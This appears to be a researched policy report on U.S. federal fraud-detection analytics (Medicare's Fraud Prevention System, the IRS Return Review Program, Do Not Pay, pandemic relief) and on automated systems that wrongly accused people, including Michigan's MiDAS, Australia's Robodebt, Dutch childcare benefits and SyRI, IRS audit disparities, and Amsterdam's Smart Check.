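The center could not stop payments, but it sent its findings to whoever had requested them, usually an inspector general. After Hurricane Sandy, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security submitted the names of 104 recipients of debris-removal contracts worth $329 million. The analysts found tax liens, bankruptcies and companies with a history of fraud whose heads seemed to have relationships with city officials. Partly because of these findings, the inspector general's office opened three criminal investigations and carried out four audits. The center also helped confirm that a federal housing employee had stolen more than $843,000 by selling government-owned homes cheaply to his own shell companies. He received a 26-month sentence.

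Over two fiscal years the center researched about 1.7 million people and organizations that had received a total of $36.4 billion in federal funds. That figure does not measure how much fraud the center found. GAO's evidence for the center's value came mainly from cases like these and from interviews with its users.

The board's authority expired on September 30, 2015. The DATA Act of 2014 allowed Treasury to take over the center's assets, but Treasury declined. Treasury officials told GAO that the hardware was aging and that they would have to recruit staff competitively, buy the software again and negotiate a new agreement for each federal data set. Treasury also lacked the board's law enforcement powers, which had let the center handle evidence for grand juries. Government Executive (2015) noted that Treasury offered to consult the center's experts instead. Some large inspector general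 offices planned to build their own tools, while some smaller ones said they could not afford to. GAO suggested that Congress ask the inspectors general's council to propose a replacement, and the council liked the idea but had no money for it.

### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

In 2010 Congress gave the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, $100 million for software to catch bad claims before paying them. CMS launched the Fraud Prevention System on June 30, 2011. It mainly analyses claims that doctors, hospitals and suppliers send to traditional Medicare. Some of its models detect sudden jumps in a provider's billing or compare it with similar providers. Others measure how far patients live from the provider, or flag anyone who bills for more than 24 hours of care in a day. The system gives suspicious providers a risk score. According to GAO's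 *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026), some of the models use machine learning, but CMS did not use generative AI to identify fraud.

The scores go to regional contractors that investigate fraud for CMS. The contractors interview patients, visit providers and review medical records, and can then recommend that CMS suspend a provider's payments or revoke its right to bill Medicare. CMS officials told GAO that they had no authority to deny a claim based on analytics alone. This limit protects honest providers from the model's false positives.

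The Fraud Prevention System automatically denies some claims using fixed rules. GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) describes a rule that blocks doctors from raising their fees by misstating where they treated a patient. In fiscal 2016 these rules denied nearly 324,000 claims and saved $20.4 million, or about $63 a claim. That year, the system's leads produced 22 percent of the contractors' fraud investigations. Contractors said it helped them find and rank suspects faster but generally did not help them gather evidence faster.

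### Identified savings and actual savings

Congress required the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) to certify the system's savings for its first three years, so its results are unusually well documented. CMS reported two figures. "Identified" savings are the full value of the improper payments tied to the system's leads. "Adjusted" savings are the part that CMS can reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying, judging by past experience. For 2014, HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015) certified $454.0 million in identified savings and $133.2 million in adjusted savings:

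| Action against the provider | Identified savings ($ million) | Adjusted savings ($ million) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to law enforcement | 142.3 | 8.4 | 6% |
| Demand for repayment | 134.8 | 20.8 | 15% |
| Loss of the right to bill | 135.6 | 75.2 | 55% |
| Review of claims before payment | 24.0 | 14.2 | 59% |
| Automatic denial or rejection | 7.5 | 5.1 | 69% |
| Suspension of payments | 9.8 | 9.5 | 96% |
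| Total | 454.0 | 133.2 | 29% |

Nearly all the money that CMS withheld counted as a saving, but it never recovered most of the money it had already paid. In 2019 HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes* examined why only about 10 percent of the first two categories survived adjustment. The contractors that collected overpayments often learned of them late and then had trouble collecting from providers. The investigators also had no standard way to value referrals to law enforcement. CMS had carried out the report's recommendations by August 2020.

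More than half of even the adjusted figure is a projection of what providers would have collected if CMS had not revoked their right to bill. It is also hard to tell how much of the savings came from the software. In one case, the system added two suspects to an investigation that other sources had started, and HHS OIG counted the full $16 million in identified savings because it had no way to divide the sum. One contractor, however, claimed $981,000 for an action based entirely on its own analysis, because an analyst had found a matching lead from the system while the action was under way. HHS OIG refused to count savings like these, which helps explain why contractors reported $586 million for the year and it certified only $454.0 million.

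The system's apparent return depends on which savings figure is used. It cost $46.9 million in 2014 and returned $2.84 per dollar in adjusted savings, or $9.68 in identified savings. In the previous reporting year, the adjusted return was only $1.34. CMS said it would still base decisions about expansion mainly on identified savings, arguing that the system was meant to find suspicious providers, that recovery depended on many other processes, and that the system deterred fraud in ways that were hard to measure.

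CMS has a point about the models, since one that correctly flags an overpayment has worked even if the provider has since gone bankrupt. But an agency deciding whether to spend more on the whole system needs to know how much money comes back, and HHS OIG was right to insist on that. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment* still tracked the trend using identified savings, and gave a return of $11.5 to 1 for 2015.

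The models themselves were also hard to judge. HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* found that CMS could not trace savings to individual models. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System* (2012), the first annual report to Congress, said the agency was considering a correction for legitimate services and for denials that providers overturned on appeal. Neither savings figure includes what an investigation or a suspended payment costs an honest provider.

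CMS's more recent figures are much larger. For fiscal years 2022 to 2024, it estimated that its fraud contractors' cases had prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, and it linked $2.06 billion of that to the Fraud Prevention System. GAO, which did not independently check the estimates, said CMS links a case to the system whenever the system's data helped develop the lead, even if the data made no real difference afterward. About $7 billion of the total came from revocations in 2024 that CMS did not link to the system. Most of that involved an alleged scheme in which 15 suppliers billed more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients never received. CMS said it had suspended payments in time to stop over 99 percent of the money. If so, the suspension was a success, but one scheme and a projection account for much of the three-year total. Recovered overpayments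 came to $652 million.

CMS replaced the original software with an upgraded version in March 2017, under a contract worth nearly $92 million, and was still using the upgraded version in 2026. CMS decided against extending the system to Medicaid in every state, partly because the states' rules, computer systems and data differed too much.

### The IRS Return Review Program

The IRS has an advantage over Medicare because it already holds years of records on most of the people it pays. In 2009 it began developing the Return Review Program to replace a fraud detection system from the 1990s. The new program became its main system for screening individual refunds in 2017. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2018), the IRS made the change after tests in which the new program found more fraudulent returns with a lower false detection rate (the share of selected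 returns that turn out to be legitimate).

GAO's *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018) describes how the program handles a return that claims a refund. The program compares the return with the taxpayer's three previous years of filings and with reports from employers and banks. It then applies predictive models, more than 1,000 yes-or-no rules and a clustering tool that groups returns sharing suspicious features. Each return receives several scores. If a score passes a threshold, the program automatically selects the return and freezes the refund. Managers set the thresholds based partly on how many returns their staff can review.

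If the program flags a return for possible identity theft, the IRS writes to the taxpayer and holds the refund until they prove their identity. For other suspected fraud, the program holds the refund for 14 days while an examiner screens the return and may call the employer. After that, processing resumes automatically. Returns that score just below the thresholds can wait an extra week.

In the 2017 filing season, the program selected about 857,000 returns for possible identity theft and 219,000 for other fraud, together less than 1 percent of the nearly 158 million filed. The IRS reported that it stopped $4.4 billion in invalid refunds that season, including $3.3 billion in identity theft. The figure avoids the main weakness of Medicare's identified savings because these refunds were never paid, but it can include refunds owed to honest taxpayers. The IRS treats a return as confirmed identity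 theft if the taxpayer does not answer its letter or fails the identity check, and an honest taxpayer may not respond because they have moved or given up trying to get through by phone.

Some thieves passed the IRS's identity check. GAO's *Identity Theft and Tax Fraud* (2016) found that the IRS asked questions that only the real taxpayer should be able to answer, but a thief with enough stolen personal information could answer them too. Overall, the IRS estimated that thieves attempted at least $12.2 billion in identity theft refund fraud in 2016 and obtained at least $1.7 billion.

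By March 2018 the IRS had spent about $419 million on developing and running the program. From January 2015 to November 2017, it credited the program with stopping more than $6.51 billion in refunds, about 15 times the cost. The true gain is smaller, because the old system would have caught some of the same fraud.

Better data improved the screening more cheaply than new software could have. Employers report wages on Form W-2, and until 2017 many of these forms arrived after the IRS had paid the refunds. Congress then moved up the employers' deadline and told the IRS to hold refunds that included certain tax credits. In a report issued six months before its account of the program, GAO found that these changes helped the IRS catch fraud. But the IRS was still loading the forms into the program weekly rather than daily in 2018, and Accounting Today's *IRS Return Review Program had mixed success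 in catching fraud* reported TIGTA's finding that late forms limited what the program could do.

During the 2017 filing season, the IRS switched off one of the program's rules, which was selecting legitimate returns, and adjusted a filter that was selecting more returns than expected. It also found that the program had not frozen about 11,000 returns it had selected for possible identity theft. Staff corrected that error within three days of finding it, but some refunds may already have gone out.

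The Return Review Program remained in use, but TIGTA's *The Return Review Program Increases Fraud Detection* (2017) reported that the old system would be fully retired later than planned. GAO urged the IRS to consider using the program to help choose taxpayers for audit, a process in which researchers later found racial bias.

### Do Not Pay

Do Not Pay screens the payees of many agencies, whereas the Medicare and IRS systems each serve one program. Agencies send it the names and identifying numbers of people or businesses, which it checks against death records and lists of barred contractors and others who should not receive federal money. It can run these checks before an award, before a payment or afterward. It also searches payment files for duplicates and for identifying numbers that appear under more than one name. GAO reported in 2015 that Do Not Pay matched up to $2.5 trillion in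 payments a year. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told GovCIO Media & Research that it was an application rather than a database (*AI-Based Tools Help Treasury Fight Fraud, GAO Report Says*).

The agency that owes the money, not Treasury, decides what to do about a match. This is sensible, because a name on a list may belong to someone else or have nothing to do with the payment. It also means the service saves money only if agencies use it and follow up on its matches.

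For years, Do Not Pay's death records were incomplete. The Social Security Administration could give Treasury only a limited version of its full death file, which omitted many deaths reported by states. Congress eventually ordered the agency to provide the full file for three years, starting in December 2023. Treasury calculated a net benefit of $109 million in the first year, according to Thomas, and projected at least $330 million over the three years. That is a good return for access to a file the government already had. But most improper payments go to living people, and the first-year benefit was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the improper payments that agencies estimate each year.

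### Pandemic relief

In March 2020 Congress wanted to get money to households and businesses within weeks, so it removed checks that would have slowed payment. The Paycheck Protection Program made forgivable loans through banks, which could rely on a borrower's own statement that the business qualified. Its first $349 billion ran out in 13 days. The Small Business Administration (SBA) also made disaster loans directly, and Congress prohibited it from requiring tax returns for these loans and let it approve applicants on credit scores alone. A new unemployment program for self-employed workers initially accepted people's own statements about their work and earnings. Congress tightened the rules for the disaster loans and the unemployment program in December 2020, after much of the money had gone out.

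There was a good case for speed, since a business that waited months for a careful review might have closed. But some checks need not have taken months, because software can quickly compare a name, birth date and Social Security number with government records, as the inspectors general later demonstrated.

The same relief law created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, another group of inspectors general with a temporary mandate. In 2021 Congress gave it $40 million, which it used to build the Pandemic Analytics Center of Excellence. The center did much of what the Recovery Operations Center had done. It gathered data on relief programs, searched for links between suspicious applications, and helped inspectors general and law enforcement agencies with investigations. It needed new staff, software and data agreements because nobody had kept the old center going.

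The committee described one of its best-known searches in a fraud alert in January 2023. Its analysts began with more than 33 million applications to the two SBA loan programs and picked out suspicious-looking Social Security numbers. They then asked the Social Security Administration whether it had issued each number and whether the name and birth date on the application matched its records. Of the numbers that failed these checks, 69,323 had been used to obtain $5.4 billion in loans and grants, or about $78,000 per number.

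The committee accurately called the numbers "questionable" and the fraud "potential", because a typing mistake or a change of name after marriage can make an honest application fail the same test. An invented number is stronger evidence of fraud, but investigators still have to find out who used it. Before payment, the SBA could have handled a mismatch by asking the applicant for another document. By 2023, the same mismatch required an investigation and an attempt to recover money the recipient might have spent years earlier.

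The SBA also searched its own files after GAO recommended that it make better use of data analytics. It ran simple rules over every Paycheck Protection loan made before September 2020 and identified $4.7 billion in loans that were misused or went to ineligible borrowers. That was roughly 0.9 percent of the about $525 billion the program had lent by then. Thomas stressed that the tool only looked for indicators and did not use AI.

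Other estimates were far higher. In June 2023 the SBA's inspector general estimated that the two loan programs had paid out more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent loans and grants. The SBA put the likely fraud at $36 billion and objected that the inspector general had counted suspicious-looking loans that staff reviewed and found to be legitimate. As with Medicare's savings, much of the gap came from how far each side trusted a flag as a sign of fraud. The $4.7 billion covers only part of one program and includes misuse that may not have been fraud, so it is not comparable with either estimate.

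### The case for a permanent center

In March 2022 GAO asked Congress to establish a permanent analytics center for the inspectors general and to give Do Not Pay permanent access to the full death file. The history of the two temporary centers supports the first request, because data agreements take a long time to negotiate and the Recovery Board could not transfer its agreements to Treasury when it closed. Small inspector general offices also cannot afford their own analysts, and a fraud ring that steals from several programs at once may look unremarkable to an agency that sees only its own claims.

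Health insurance provides some evidence for that last argument. CMS and private insurers pooled their claims through a partnership that began in 2012. One of its studies found providers whose bills to each insurer were feasible but together covered more services than they could have performed in a day. The catheter case shows what can happen when information is not shared. Until December 2025, CMS generally did not tell insurers that cover patients' share of Medicare bills when it had suspended payments to a provider. Private insurers' representatives estimated that the insurers may have paid tens of millions of dollars to the suspected catheter suppliers, and state Medicaid agencies paid at least $196,000.

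CMS kept silent because it was concerned about due process and the privacy of providers, whom it suspends on suspicion before an investigation is complete. It eventually began sending insurers a list of suspended providers, on the condition that they could not refuse payment just because a provider was on it and needed evidence of their own. This reasonable compromise resembles the older rule that an agency must verify a computer match before cutting someone's benefits.

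Poor data was a more basic objection. In 2023 GAO found that incomplete and inconsistent records on disaster-aid contractors limited the housing department's ability to oversee fraud controls. A central service would inherit gaps like these and could spread one agency's error to every other agency that used it. Thomas warned in 2025 that bad data makes an AI model less reliable and that an error-prone system would damage trust in the whole effort. GAO proposed testing the data for each intended use and having people who understand both fraud and the software check the results. These checks can catch many mistakes if agencies have enough such people, but GAO had repeatedly reported that they did not.

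Congress had already relaxed privacy law somewhat in 2012, when the act that wrote Do Not Pay into law allowed matching agreements for the service to run for up to three years, twice the usual initial period. Treasury still had to agree terms with each agency that supplied data and review them periodically. This process kept a record of why each file was available and how Treasury could use it, but it was slow, which was one of the main complaints of people who wanted more sharing.

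A permanent center might not have prevented much of the pandemic fraud. The Recovery Operations Center mostly helped investigators, and it could not have overruled a law that barred the SBA from asking for tax returns. Lack of access to data was not always the obstacle either. Between July 2015 and August 2023, GAO made 47 recommendations to agencies about using data analytics against fraud, such as checking applicants' statements about themselves against other records. In 2024 the Defense Department rejected another recommendation, to make analytics part of its fraud strategy, for instance by checking whether companies that claimed to be small businesses really were. The strongest argument for a permanent center is therefore that it would have its data agreements signed and its matches tested before the next emergency, so Congress and the agencies could use it before paying if they chose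 to. So far Congress has only extended a temporary body. In July 2025, less than three months before the pandemic committee was due to close, it extended the committee's life to 2034.

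## Automated fraud detection that accused the wrong people, 2013 to 2025

Medicare's contractors had to investigate a provider before CMS would act on a risk score. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software without requiring an investigation first, and over the next two years the agency issued tens of thousands of fraud findings that the state later withdrew. Australia and the Netherlands had larger scandals. These cases give better evidence of harm than the federal systems do, because courts and public inquiries examined them in detail. Some of the agencies had data too coarse for the purpose, some used a bad rule or model, some lacked the legal power to do what they did, and most gave the accused no practical way to object.

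### Michigan's MiDAS

Judge David Lawson described the Michigan system in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, due back within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. The agency's rules treated failure to respond as intentional fraud, along with certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The program could not assess intent. Lawson called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It applied fixed rules, much like those the SBA later used to flag doubtful loans, but in Michigan the results were findings of fraud.

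Claimants had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding. After that, the agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If they didn't pay, it took their tax refunds and garnished their wages. Because of the agency's notification errors, many learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency could also act long after someone had stopped claiming. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, but the agency issued its finding in May 2015, demanding $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She was no longer seeking benefits, so she had been deleting the agency's emails and not reading the letters in her online account.

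The wage data caused a separate problem. Employers reported pay by the quarter, but eligibility for unemployment benefits is decided week by week. The agency spread each quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. A worker who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $462 every week, including the seven without work. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended spreading wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. CSG advised that an examiner review the software's recommended decisions, but the agency automated the decisions.

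The state eventually reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that claimants had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave these results, from which the approximate numbers of reversals follow:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
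|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher error rate of 93 percent, but that figure came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The final figure for software-only cases is better to quote.

A reversal did not always mean that the agency had paid the right amount. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. If so, MiDAS was right about the improper payment and wrong about the fraud. This account deserves some caution because the agency was judging its own record. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covered an interim review of cases with some staff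 involvement, attributed 72 percent of reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, a method the US Labor Department had disallowed. Reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of these claimants may have been overpaid, but the agency had no evidence of it.

Local television reports and lawsuits exposed the problem. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In April 2016 the state's auditor general found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported. To settle a federal lawsuit, the state agreed to stop collecting on the automated findings and to review them. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

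The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but compensation took longer. The agency had demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who had been entitled to all his benefits. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It withdrew its finding three months later. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could sue the state for damages over such a denial of due process. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create that remedy. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts weigh several factors, and would have allowed no damages in this case.

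A judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims in Bauserman v. State* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, but the settlement covered only people whose money the state had taken without a hearing, and an earlier ruling on filing deadlines had already narrowed the group. Lawyers received 9,989 submissions, and WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reported that a little over 3,000 people would be paid.

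Individual officials escaped liability. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that cutting off benefits without notice or a hearing would violate a clearly established right. By 2023, only four plaintiffs remained, and none had lost ongoing benefits. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the same court held two supervisors immune because no earlier case had clearly condemned the notices and appeals offered to these four. The court did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

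### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual wages. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had reported with their annual earnings in tax office records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process. The software divided annual pay by the 26 fortnights in a year. If the result was higher than the recipient had reported for a fortnight on benefit, the department asked the recipient to prove they had not underreported their earnings. If they could not, it demanded repayment. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were years old.

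Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no earnings while on benefit for the other half. The annual total is A$26,000:

| Period | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit, no work | A$0 | A$1,000 |

The averaged figure makes it look as though the person hid A$1,000 of income in each of 13 fortnights. Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The software would calculate that each payment should have been 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 lower. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$5,525, about 70 percent of the A$7,800 that the person was properly paid, even though the person owes nothing.

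Someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and reported nothing would have the same annual total and, under these rules, would really owe the A$5,525. The two people can't be told apart from the tax record, however accurate it is, and a more advanced model using only that record could not have told them apart either.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analyzed official data for the later inquiry, found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable income, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* described. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. In Austaxpolicy, Whiteford noted that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

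Officials had reason to know this was unlawful before the scheme began, because lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and accepted that the system was lawful. The department kept relying on averaged income alone until after the Solicitor-General, the government's second law officer, advised in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law.

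By then the government had asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, which it promised to refund. Every debt that relied on averaging lacked a legal basis, but nobody knows how many of these people had actually been overpaid, so it is hard to give an error rate comparable with Michigan's.

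A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It found that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted the same day in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with power to audit such systems.

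The inquiry also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the commission found that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet submission and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015. It sent nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial. The finding about Wilson changes how one should read the Ombudsman's 2017 conclusion, because the quality of an outside review depends on the documents the agency hands over.

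Australia is still paying compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) approved A$112 million on top of the refunds. After the Royal Commission uncovered what officials had known, the claimants' lawyers appealed, and the government agreed to a second settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on June 23, 2026. Most payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

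SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, or about A$3,800 each before the litigation funder's cut. The split proposed to the Federal Court of Australia (2025) left A$403.55 million for their claims. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the funder went to the appeals court over its payout in August 2026. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. Some of the harm was beyond compensation. The judge who approved the settlement thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

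### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks entitlement later. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past applications that staff had marked correct or incorrect. The model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Employees reviewed the highest-scoring applications but were not told why the model had selected them.

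A high score could ruin a family because the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €15,000 in a year but could not document a few hundred euros of the family's own contribution might have to repay the full €15,000. If officials decided that the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused an affordable payment plan. Parents often could not find out which document was missing. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the strict reading for years. It abandoned that reading only in October 2019, when it held that the authority could consider whether a repayment was proportionate.

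Some of this began with a team of human investigators rather than an algorithm. The team targeted whole childcare agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of every parent who used them. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticized its treatment of 232 families in one such case. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament then exposed the rest. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), and the government resigned in January 2021.

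The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that December for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The state offered each affected parent at least €30,000. About 70,000 parents had applied by 2025, and officials had accepted more than 40,000 as victims. Because people chose whether to apply, and human investigators rather than the model had selected many of them, that proportion is not the model's error rate.

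### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate Dutch system for finding benefit, tax and labor fraud. A 2014 law let agencies combine up to 17 categories of data about people in a chosen area, including work, housing, debts and benefits. The software applied a risk model to pseudonymized records. If the model flagged someone, the labor ministry could restore the person's identity and send a risk report to the agencies. Cities used it mainly in poor neighborhoods. The government refused to disclose the model, arguing that people would learn to evade it.

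Civil rights groups sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not told people that it had processed their data or why the model had flagged them, and the court could not check how the model worked. The court also saw a risk that the system would treat poor or immigrant neighborhoods unfairly. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

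The judges objected that neither a citizen nor a court could have found out whether SyRI had falsely accused anyone, though they did not find that it had. The ruling goes further than the American Privacy Act, which doesn't require an agency to explain a risk model. The court wanted enough information for someone outside the agencies to test the system. It did not demand that the state publish every threshold, which a critic could argue would let fraudsters stay just below them.

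### Racial disparity in IRS audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and roughly 780,000 audits. Tax returns do not ask about race, and the IRS does not use it to choose audits.

The researchers had to infer race. For each taxpayer, they estimated the probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighborhood, using Bayes' rule:

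P(Black | f, s, g) ∝ P(Black | s) × P(f | Black) × P(g | Black)

Here f is the first name, s the surname and g the neighborhood. The researchers did the same calculation for the other racial groups and scaled the results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, names and neighborhoods are unrelated, which is only roughly true. The researchers checked the method against voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race.

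The range of 2.9 to 4.7 comes from two ways of using these probabilities. One method counts a taxpayer with a 70 percent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the groups and tends to understate the gap. The other fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability and compares its values at 0 and 100 percent. It tends to overstate the gap if neighborhoods with more Black residents have higher audit rates for everyone. The researchers showed that the true figure lies between the two estimates under conditions that the North Carolina data supported. Even the lower estimate is nearly three to one, so imprecise guesses about race don't account for the gap.

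Most of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Black taxpayers made about 21 percent of these claims but faced 43 percent of the audits. Differences in family type or income did not explain this.

The researchers then used data from the IRS's random audits, which measure compliance, to train models with different goals and compare whom each would select. Models trained to find the largest total of underreported tax did not select Black claimants at higher rates, but models trained to find returns likely to contain any error, or credits claimed by mistake, did.

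Which returns an agency audits depends on its goal. Suppose one return has a 90 percent chance of a $500 error in a credit, worth $450 on average, and another has a 30 percent chance of hiding $8,000 in tax, worth $2,400. An agency that wants few fruitless audits would pick the first, and one that wants the most money would pick the second. In the real data, the larger sums often involved unreported business income, which was more common among non-Black claimants. The IRS could check most credit claims cheaply by letter, while business income often needs a skilled examiner, so the choice of target was partly a budget decision. Auditing refundable credits first is also defensible, because the IRS pays them out in cash and may never get the money back.

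A claimant who does not answer the IRS's audit letter can lose the credit by default, the same weakness as in Michigan. However, an audit is not an accusation of fraud, and the study did not measure how many Black taxpayers wrongly lost a credit. In May 2023 IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency's own initial work supported the study's finding. That September the IRS said it would substantially reduce letter audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and several other credits, and it began changing how it selected returns for these audits.

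### Amsterdam's Smart Check

After the childcare scandal, Amsterdam's officials tried to build a welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, that avoided the known mistakes. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the attempt. Smart Check scored new welfare applications and recommended some for investigation. It used 15 characteristics, such as applicants' assets and past benefit claims, but not nationality, gender or age. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score, and had outsiders review it. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

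The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations. The first version wrongly flagged immigrants and men more often than others, although its inputs did not include nationality or gender. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, and the measured bias nearly disappeared. The city then tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers did, without being clearly better at finding problems. The city dropped the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

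A three-month pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group, so chance may explain part of the reversal. The pilot is still strong evidence against relying on fairness tests run on old files, because those files covered people whom investigators had already chosen to examine, a different population from new applicants.

Another difficulty, which careful design can't remove, is that equal false positive rates can conflict with equally reliable flags. Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 applicants in group A and 5 percent of 1,000 in group B have a serious error in their application. A model catches 80 percent of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10 percent of the correct applications. Group A gets 80 true flags and 90 false ones, so 47 percent of its flags are right. Group B gets 40 true flags and 95 false ones, so only 30 percent are right. Lowering the false positive rate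 for group B would make the flags equally reliable but the false positive rates unequal. The city, rather than its statisticians, has to decide which kind of equality it wants.

In one way, Smart Check supports the case for careful design. The city compared the model with existing practice, found that it did not help, and stopped before using it widely. Michigan and Australia ran no trial that could realistically have led them to reject their systems.

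### Which repairs would have helped

Better data would have solved most of the Robodebt problem, because fortnightly payslips show who was working in each period. Weekly wage data would have helped in Michigan too, but MiDAS would still have treated an unanswered letter as proof of intent to defraud. In the Netherlands, removing nationality from the model would have changed who was checked first, but the demands for full repayment would have remained.

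Clear legal limits, by contrast, can protect people even when the software is wrong. The 1988 American rule that an agency must independently verify matched income before cutting a benefit would have forbidden Robodebt's central step. It would not have helped everyone in Michigan, because it covers only certain matches involving federal programs or records. Australian law already prohibited what the department did, but the prohibition failed for four years because officials concealed the legal advice and few recipients could afford to challenge a debt in court.

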